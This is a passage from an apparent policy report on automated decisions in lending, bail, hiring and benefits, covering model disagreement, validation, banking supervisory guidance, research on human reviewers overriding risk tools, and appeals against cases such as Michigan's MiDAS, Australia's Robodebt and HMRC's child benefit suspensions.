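Developers usually choose one model from many that perform about equally well. In Los Angeles, many of the methods that Rodolfa and colleagues tried produced lists with a precision between 70% and 80%. Since 18,374 people returned, two lists of 150 could in theory have the same precision but no names in common.

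Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally good models make conflicting predictions about the same people. Suppose two lending models are each 90% accurate, so each makes 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 applications. They agree about everyone if they make the same mistakes, but disagree about 200 applicants if all their mistakes are different. Whether those 200 people get a loan then depends on which model the lender bought.

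One measure of disagreement among equally good models, called ambiguity, is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of them. Another, discrepancy, is the largest share of decisions that would change if the institution switched to a single rival model. A developer can estimate both by retraining the model many times, for example on different random samples of the data, keeping the versions that perform almost as well as the best one, and counting the decisions that conflict.

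Wang, Han and colleagues give a reason to expect many equally good models in criminal justice. They tested twelve prediction problems, covering six kinds of offence over two periods, and complex models did not do significantly better on any of them than models a person could follow. Similar average performance doesn't show how often models disagree about individual defendants, but a court makes that disagreement unnecessarily hard to check if it uses a secret, complex model when a simple public one is just as accurate.

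A model that fails this test could still decide the cases on which competing models agree. The remaining cases should go to a person or get the more lenient outcome, because the data don't clearly support either answer. But models trained on the same flawed records may all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right.

### Better results than the realistic alternative

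Greiner and colleagues studied 6,345 cases in McLean County and found moderate evidence that the Public Safety Assessment's scores were valid. They warn that no validation study can show whether a county is better off with a tool than without one. Judges might ignore the scores, use them badly, or already be making much the same decisions without them.

The best way to find out whether a model is reliable enough to decide alone is a randomised trial, like the one that assigned car loan applications to underwriters or to an automated system. If that isn't possible, an institution can record the model's predictions for a few months while its staff decide as usual, then compare the two in cases where the outcome is known. This is weaker evidence, because the staff's decisions determine which outcomes are known.

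An institution should compare its model with an alternative it would really use. A benefits agency whose officials have five minutes for each file shouldn't compare its model with an ideal official who has an hour. But if the agency could afford to hire more people, it shouldn't assume that the five minutes are fixed. In bail cases, one realistic alternative is to release a whole group of defendants and remind them of their court dates.

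A model must be more accurate than the alternative before accuracy can justify giving it the final say, and even then it may not be accurate enough. If neither the model nor the judges can identify people whose risk is above the break-even probability, the court should detain fewer people rather than let whichever makes fewer mistakes decide. Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using the Public Safety Assessment to support judges, not to replace their judgement.

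### Harm that can be undone

Even a model that passes every other test will make mistakes, so the institution needs to know how those mistakes affect people. It can follow up reversed decisions and record how long each person waited and what they lost in the meantime. A refused borrower who gets the same loan a week later may have lost little, but a defendant wrongly jailed for a month cannot get that time back.

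When the harm can't be undone, the model should decide alone only on a milder first step, such as a short hold on a suspicious payment.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks have official guidance on several of these tests. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US federal agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It describes sound practice as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring the model as customers and markets change, and having it challenged by independent experts who have enough standing to get it changed. If a business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validating it, but should then consider limiting its use or watching it more closely.

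The agencies set no minimum level of reliability, leaving each bank to choose its own performance thresholds. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism simply for not following it, although regulators can still act against breaches of the law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Because they define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, a bank could follow the guidance carefully without estimating how many good borrowers it had refused, unless those refusals were costing it money.

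The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the one of the three agencies that supervises national banks, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also used the bulletin to withdraw its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Their April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners that mainly covers those systems, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence." Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. The framework's illustrative scoring depends partly on whether a decision can be reversed. It puts real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting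 in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

Examiners may also look closely at systems that release fraud holds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that testing a system once may not be enough if updates or new instructions can change its behaviour. But the framework creates no new requirements. Neither it nor the April guidance requires a bank to put a person in charge when a model's reliability falls below a given level.

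State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for managing model risk. They apply to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that firms do not have to follow the principles to get this permission, and that they have 12 months to comply after first receiving it. The principles do not apply to a lender that automates its refusals but lacks this permission, although other laws still do.

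## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

When an institution can't show that a model is reliable enough to decide alone, it usually has a person review the model's decisions. This helps only if reviewers can tell when the model is wrong and correct more mistakes than they introduce.

A reviewer might improve decisions in ordinary cases, for example by knowing something about a defendant that isn't in the records. A reviewer might also notice that the model has stopped working because conditions have changed. Nearly all the research is about ordinary cases, and in most of it, reviewers added little or made the results worse.

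### What oversight policies assume

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful." Green argues that they all assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't.

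One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations can make people trust the wrong ones more.

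People also reject good advice. Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Frequent disagreement with an algorithm therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is deciding well, because the reviewer may be replacing correct results with wrong ones. Some official guidance, however, treats frequent agreement as a sign that the reviewer isn't really deciding.

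Green sees a deeper problem in asking staff to correct the predictions of an algorithm that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do. This is a strong objection when the possible error is in the risk estimate, since an official has no obvious way to tell that a 30% risk should have been 20%. It is weaker for errors of fact, because an official can notice that a criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name without predicting anything. Green also cites an evaluation of the Allegheny child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors.

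His other main objection is that oversight shifts blame to people with little control over the system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation," yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the system, and those who had chosen it could avoid responsibility.

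Courts can also rely on human oversight. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is only worth using if it can change the sentence, and in that case the court needs evidence that judges will recognise a bad score. He proposes that, before using an algorithm with human oversight, agencies publish evidence that both work and win public approval.

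### Twelve seconds for each traveller

A reviewer may have no realistic chance to disagree with the model. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated system in which a person rubber-stamps the results. Rules written for fully automated decisions may not apply to such a system, even though the person has almost no influence.

One of Wagner's examples is software that analyses airline passenger records and flags people for border police to search. Officers can ignore its suggestions, but the EU's border agency says that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner doubts that officers have much longer to assess a computer's warning, though the 12-second figure is for ordinary border checks. He also claims that officers would follow every lead, but his evidence is conversations with people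 familiar with the work.

He has firmer evidence about drivers of partly self-driving cars. In the studies he cites, drivers took around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 280 metres in 10 seconds. The driver may be legally responsible for a crash even if no driver could have taken control in time to prevent it.

Office work can be just as rushed. An analyst who has to clear 500 held payments in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each, which isn't long enough to phone a customer.

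### When judges overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study of overrides. It analyses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% of its recommendations overall.

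A judge might overrule the tool because she wants to jail more or fewer people, so an override doesn't necessarily mean that either of them predicted badly. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. Like the New York researchers, they used differences between lenient and strict judges, in this case to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

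At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The comparison with random choice is the less certain result. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, and that 13.8% of those released would if it followed the tool. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. By these estimates, the tool was only slightly better than chance at choosing whom to release, so a small error in them could change whether many judges appear to do better or worse than chance. However, the main findings were similar with other estimation methods.

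Roughly six of the 62 judges (about 10%) did better than the tool. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar records, so a court couldn't identify them by counting overrides. Their experience and political affiliations were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the tool did not consider. In a survey, they said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which were of little use in predicting risk. They became much more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while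 on release. This change did not detectably reduce misconduct.

A court would find it hard to act on these differences. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably who was good at overruling the tool.

The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is good evidence against relying on overrides in a hurried court, but a judge who had half an hour with the defendant and both lawyers might do better.

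### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In a more direct test of a score's effect on decisions, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen set of bail cases and withheld it in the others. The judge chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a signature bond, which doesn't. The assessment came with a recommendation for one or the other.

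*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of the trial, found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour. There were hints in preliminary data that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly updated version of the data. The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's case counts.

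| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Assessment recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the recommendations somewhat more often after seeing them, but imposed cash bail at almost the same rate. To find out whether the decisions had become more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to account for the missing outcomes of defendants who didn't get a signature bond. They could do this because the cases were randomly assigned, so both sets should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released.

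Suppose that without the score, a judge releases 75 of every 100 defendants, of whom 60 behave well and 15 don't. With the score, she again releases 75, but 63 behave well and 12 don't. She has made three fewer mistaken releases. She has also imposed bail on three fewer people who didn't need it, since the total number of defendants who don't need bail is the same in both cases. She therefore makes six fewer mistakes with the score, even though nobody knows how many she makes altogether.

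In the actual trial, the judge's error rate did not change. Automatically following the recommendations would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent offences, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model the researchers tested also did worse than the judge.

This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a tool. The difference may be partly due to how the two studies made the comparison. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only the choice of whom to release. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and the error rate counted unnecessary bail and a missed offence equally. A tool that ranks people well can do worse in such a comparison because somebody set its threshold too low. In that case, the judge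 was right to ignore many of its recommendations, and a court that automated them would have made worse decisions.

### Disagreement about the goal

Judges may also overrule a score because they have goals other than reducing offences. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool for felony sentencing in Virginia. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, so the scores did influence judges. But judges systematically departed from the recommendations, and Stevenson and Doleac detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in incarceration.

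When the researchers simulated full compliance with the tool, the largest change was that defendants under 23 went to prison relatively more often. Younger people tend to get higher risk scores, but a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy. If she departs from the tool for that reason, she isn't making a prediction error, and an institution can't count her decision as a failure of oversight until it decides whether she is entitled to that view.

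A recommendation can also change how much a judge risks by being lenient. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice lacks that protection, so she may follow the tool even when she believes it is wrong.

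Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on judges in *Man and machine* and concluded that predictive tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A small effect on judges limits both the harm from bad scores and the benefit from good ones.

### Applicants whom nobody reads

Employers face the same difficulty with far more cases. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overruled an algorithm's recommendations hired worse employees. Many managers, however, never consider an override.

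The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. Most of them thought the software only supported their staff's decisions.

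The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of how this happens. A tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager clicks to reject the red candidates, but those rejections are in effect automated, unlike the decisions about green candidates.

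The number of applications makes it hard for recruiters to read them all. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. At five minutes each, reading them all would take a recruiter 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Reading only the top 1,000 would take just over two weeks. Recruiters save that time by not reading the applications of people the system scored low, who most need a reviewer if the score is wrong.

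When an employer checks only the candidates the software likes, the software can reject people on its own but cannot approve them. The employer learns nothing about the good candidates who were rejected.

Employers may therefore overstate how well they check a system's outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research on organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. Those figures cover many uses besides hiring, so they don't directly contradict the findings on recruitment. But a manager who carefully reads the green applications could truthfully report checking the system's output.

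The ICO found that human review was often missing, but the employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so its findings can't show how common the problem is across the country. The ICO also didn't examine what happened to the applicants. Some of the rejected candidates may have been unsuitable, and a careful reviewer might have rejected them too, so we can't tell how many mistakes human review would have prevented.

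### Noticing that conditions have changed

None of these studies tests whether reviewers notice that a model has gone out of date. The bail data that Angelova and colleagues used end on 16 March 2020, just when they would have become most useful for this question. The city temporarily stopped using its tool that day because the pandemic had halted the interviews it depended on.

Khoei's study of car loans in the pandemic is still the best evidence that people can adapt to a shock, but the underwriters in it assessed applications themselves. A reviewer who starts with a reassuring score may be slower to question it. The Allegheny staff who overrode errors more directly show people resisting a tool's mistakes, although spotting an implausible score in one family's case is different from noticing that scores in general have become less accurate.

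An individual reviewer usually sees too few outcomes to notice a gradual change. Suppose a judge releases 100 defendants a year and 15 of them would normally miss court or face a new arrest. By chance alone, the number will often be anywhere from 8 to 22. If a recession raises the underlying rate to 20%, she will probably see about 20 such cases and think it was a slightly bad year. A court that combined the results of 60 such judges would see about 1,200 cases instead of 900, a difference far too large to be chance.

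Reviewers also miss errors in cases they never see, so a recruiter who reads only the top applications won't find out that the software has begun to reject good candidates. Reviewers are more likely to hear about a dramatic failure, and the weaker bail judges reacted to one by jailing low-risk people.

People may still notice some changes before they appear in the statistics. For example, a bank's analyst may hear the same odd story from three customers in one morning. This helps only if she can report it to someone with the power to change the threshold or suspend the model. Otherwise she can correct only the cases she reviews herself.

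An institution could test its reviewers cheaply by giving them old cases with scores from a model that gets worse halfway through, without telling them about the change, and measuring how long it takes anyone to report a problem. It could also compare reviewers who see monthly outcome figures with reviewers who don't. Until someone runs such tests, institutions have little reason to rely on case-by-case review to protect against drift.

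### Making review useful

Reviewers need relevant information that the model doesn't have. The better bail judges appear to have used such information well, though Angelova and colleagues describe the evidence for this as suggestive. They also cite a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, in which algorithmic predictions did not improve decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. If an agency gives its official only the same nine facts as the model, it gets a second prediction from a less accurate predictor. It would do better to let the official phone the person concerned or ask for documents.

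Finding and using that information takes time. The cases of the border guards, drivers and recruiters show how a lack of time can make review a formality, but they don't show how much better people would do with more time. A bank could find out by randomly giving analysts two or ten minutes to review similar payments and comparing their results. If the extra eight minutes made no difference, the bank should spend the money for that time on something else.

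Reviewers must also have the power to change the result, or they can't correct even an obvious error. That power isn't enough by itself, since the bail judges had full authority to overrule the tool and most of them used it badly. It also has to be usable in practice. If staff can accept a score with a click but need a written justification and a supervisor's approval to overrule it, they have a reason to accept it. Green lists such requirements among the measures that still need testing. They may prevent careless overrides, but they could also discourage good ones.

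Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score may reduce automation bias. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved how they worked with an algorithm, but cautions that these approaches need further evaluation. The record would also let an institution compare the reviewer's first judgement, the score and the final decision with what happened. If the final decisions are no better than the scores, the review isn't improving the predictions. But reviewers have to assess each case from scratch, which removes much of the time saved by automation. A lender with many applications might do this only for a random sample.

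Random audits would also reach people whose cases nobody normally reads. Suppose a recruiter never opens 9,000 of 10,000 applications. The employer has someone read a random 300 of those 9,000 with the scores hidden, and 12 turn out to have deserved an interview. About 360 good candidates are then probably missing from the shortlist. An institution can also audit its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If an analyst misses 30 of 50 such errors, her approval of other cases is weak evidence that they are correct. The argument for audits is mainly statistical, since none of the studies of judges tests audits. According to the ICO, only a few employers regularly reviewed their hiring outcomes for bias.

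Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the tool leaves out, but they did not test whether this works. Ordinary feedback could make matters worse, because a judge may hear about someone she released who committed a crime but can never see how someone she jailed would have behaved. If she hears only about mistaken releases, she will learn to jail more people. A court could correct for this by also showing her how similar defendants behaved when her more lenient colleagues released them.

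## Whether appeals correct wrong decisions

If no reviewer catches a mistake, the person it affects may still be able to appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, appeals correct 40 of the refusals and the other 960 stand. Fairer hearings would hardly help, because 950 refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. To correct half the wrong refusals at an 80% success rate, the agency would need 62.5% of these people to appeal.

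Appeals also correct only wrong refusals. A borrower who gets a loan she can't repay has no reason to appeal, and neither does a thief whose payment goes through.

### What a high success rate shows

An agency can lose most of its appeals even if most of its refusals were right. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Fifty people who were wrongly refused appeal, and 40 of them win. Ten people who were rightly refused also appeal, and all of them lose. The success rate for appeals is 67%, but only 10% of refusals were wrong. As with Thailand's frozen accounts, the success rate can also be lower than the error rate if people with good cases don't appeal.

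Some of the best figures come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's insurance mainly for older people, and they require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

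| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| – ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| – medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, but nobody appealed another 3.6 million. If we count every reversal as a mistake, insurers were wrong in anywhere from 9.3% of their denials (if all the unappealed ones were correct) to 97.8% (if none were), and the appeals data can't narrow this range.

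A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the first request may have lacked the required documents, according to KFF. Insurers also use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but the figures don't separate denials by software from denials by staff.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched benefit records for discrepancies, decided whether recipients had committed fraud, and started collecting money from those it accused, including from their tax refunds and wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

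The system applied logic trees to answers on a questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), people had ten days to answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Certain answers triggered an automatic finding of fraud. The questionnaire didn't include the agency's reasons for suspecting them.

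Some people never had a chance to answer because the software failed to send their questionnaires or sent them to dormant online accounts. The software also searched six years of past claims, so some of the accused were people whose benefits had already ended.

The system flagged 53,633 cases. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), an article in a union newspaper. Staff were partly involved in about 28,000 other cases, where Government Technology describes the error rate as lower but still significant.

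In August 2017, the agency finished a wider review of 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. The agency also refunded $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

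Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the agency's finding of fraud was upheld in only 8% of appealed cases. The article treats this as a 92% error rate, which is probably too high for all cases, since the error rate found among people who hadn't appealed was 70%. But treating a failure to appeal as an admission of fraud would have been much less accurate.

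People had good reasons for not appealing. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Many may also not have known they could appeal, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. One bankruptcy lawyer said he had as many as 30 cases linked to debts to the agency in 2015, compared with at most one per year in earlier years.

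Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and since then has had trained staff make them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some of the accused sued, and a federal judge found that the forms hadn't properly told people they were accused of fraud. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court ruled that two supervisors weren't liable. Only four plaintiffs remained by then, and the court held that the procedures they challenged included several protections before any loss of benefits.

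### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used a much simpler rule. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income during that time. The system averages her annual income of A$19,500 to A$750 for every fortnight, so she is accused of hiding income while on benefits. Averaging is accurate only when income is steady, which is uncommon among people who move on and off benefits.

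The government introduced the scheme in 2015 and automated most of it the following year. People typically received a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online, and those who didn't could get a debt based on the average. Some first learned of the debt from a collection agency. To challenge a debt, people often had to find payslips that were several years old.

In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The debts had no lawful basis to the extent that they relied on averaging. Some of these people may still have received too much in benefits, so these figures don't show what share owed nothing.

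In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided an appeal against a Robodebt decision and ruled that averaging a person's annual income didn't prove a debt. The government neither challenged the ruling nor applied it to everyone else, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, whom it had pursued for a debt.

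### Child benefit and missing return flights

In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began stopping child benefit payments to families who appeared to have left the country. It matched benefit records against airline data to find parents who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, explains how this went wrong.

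The airline data recorded planned trips, so a parent who cancelled a flight could appear to have left. Someone who flew out and returned by ferry or train could appear never to have come back. Families in Northern Ireland often travelled through the Republic of Ireland and came home across the land border.

HMRC knew the data had limits. During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and removed parents who clearly still worked in the UK. Those staff weren't available for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It considered the check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The search also expanded from the previous 12 months to the previous five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

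By October HMRC had suspended benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. Most learned of the suspension from a letter after the payments had stopped. Simon Pilbrow had taken his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying in and out of Heathrow. HMRC told him it had no record of his return and asked him to complete a 12-page form, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

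Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the latest results in a letter to MPs. In about 23,700 closed cases, about 14,400 claimants (61%) were eligible and 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants (90%) were eligible.

The 61% could be too high or too low. HMRC stopped paying people who didn't reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up. But HMRC also began to accept confirmation by phone, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence.

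The timing of the results again shows that looking only at people who respond is misleading. At the end of November, 92% of closed cases had gone in the claimant's favour. By the end of February, after HMRC had closed most of the remaining cases, the figure had fallen to 59%.

HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October, after a rise in calls, press reports and questions from Parliament. When it resumed in March 2026, it restored the tax check and gave a month's notice before any suspension. Almost half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants.

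HMRC told the National Audit Office that it hadn't used automated decision-making, because staff carried out each suspension and assessed people's evidence. If so, the case also shows staff failing to catch bad matches before they caused harm.

### Proving a fact and disputing a prediction

MiDAS, Robodebt and the child benefit checks show what can happen when notice and appeals fail. They relied mainly on rules and data matching, so they aren't examples of a predictive model that became less accurate as conditions changed.

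Appeals may work even less well against predictions, because people who appeal, like reviewers, can spot a false record more easily than a wrong risk estimate. Pilbrow could prove that he had come home from Vienna, but a refused borrower can't prove that she would have repaid. If her file is correct, she can't show the lender an error, even when the estimate is wrong.

An individual appeal may therefore be a good remedy for bad data but a poor one for an outdated model.

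### What makes an appeal work

Notice has to reach people in time for them to use it. A message in a dormant account doesn't count, even if the agency has a record of sending it. After its first rollout, HMRC followed up its letters with calls and texts to check that people had understood them.

The notice also needs to give **reasons that people can answer**. Pilbrow's letter had its faults, but it identified the trip HMRC was asking about. The MiDAS questionnaire asked people whether they were guilty without explaining what they were accused of. A lender that uses a model should at least show the applicant the recorded facts that counted against her, so that she can check them.

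Continuing payments during a dispute matters most when someone depends on the money. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that HMRC internally justified suspending payments first partly because this would prompt people to make contact. That may have been effective, but it meant cutting off a family's income to get a response.

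A month's notice would have been cheap. At 2026–27 rates, child benefit for two children is about £195 a month. If every family in the first rollout had two children, waiting a month would have meant paying about £1.8 million more to the 9,300 ineligible claimants, compared with HMRC's estimated savings of £60 million. It could also have tried to recover the £1.8 million later. (Temporary holds on suspicious transfers are different, because a thief can make the money disappear.)

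**The burden of proof** decides what happens when neither side has good evidence. When people began to challenge MiDAS's findings, lawyers discovered that the state could offer no evidence for them, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Those findings had stood only because nobody had contested them. An agency can reasonably ask a new applicant to show that she qualifies, but it should have to show more than a suspicious match before it takes away an existing benefit or accuses someone of fraud.

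HMRC put most of the work on claimants. Its longest form had 73 questions, and it asked parents for bank statements, tickets, a school letter and a doctor's letter. It later dropped the requests for school and doctor's letters. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people only £3,200 in total compensation, or about £63 each.

Independent review may help even in cases that never reach the outside reviewer. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. Medicaid managed-care plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have no such automatic review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in the marketplaces.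 Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of outside review may encourage insurers to check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. This is only a possible explanation for the higher reversal rate, because the three groups also differ in their patients and treatments.

**Correcting similar cases** can do more than any improvement to individual appeals. After HMRC trained its new staff to check tax records, it reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November without requiring proof from those parents. Michigan's 44,000 reversals also went to people who hadn't appealed. In the opening example, if one of the 40 successful appeals revealed a faulty data source behind 600 of the refusals, the agency could correct all 600. In Robodebt, the government did harm by treating a successful appeal as one person's problem.

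The law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but when someone appeals against a refusal, the agency doesn't necessarily have to look for similar refusals.

### Advice that goes out of date

A borrower who is refused a loan may ask what she would have to change to get one next time, instead of disputing the refusal. Researchers call this recourse. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant her credit score is 50 points too low. She may need six months to a year to raise it, and by then the lender's criteria may have changed.

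One reason a lender's advice to a refused applicant can go out of date is that the lender retrains the model. Suppose the old model gave a lot of weight to credit scores, and the lender advised our applicant to raise hers by 50 points. Payment holidays then made the scores less informative, so the lender retrained the model to give more weight to job security. The applicant has now gained the 50 points, but the new model refuses her because she works in a restaurant, even though the advice was accurate when the lender gave it.

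Competition can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a lender can make only 100 loans a month, and the lowest successful score in January is 650. The lender tells a rejected applicant with a score of 600 that she needs 50 more points. She applies again in July with a score of 650, but 100 new applicants and 40 people who followed similar advice all have higher scores, so she is refused again.

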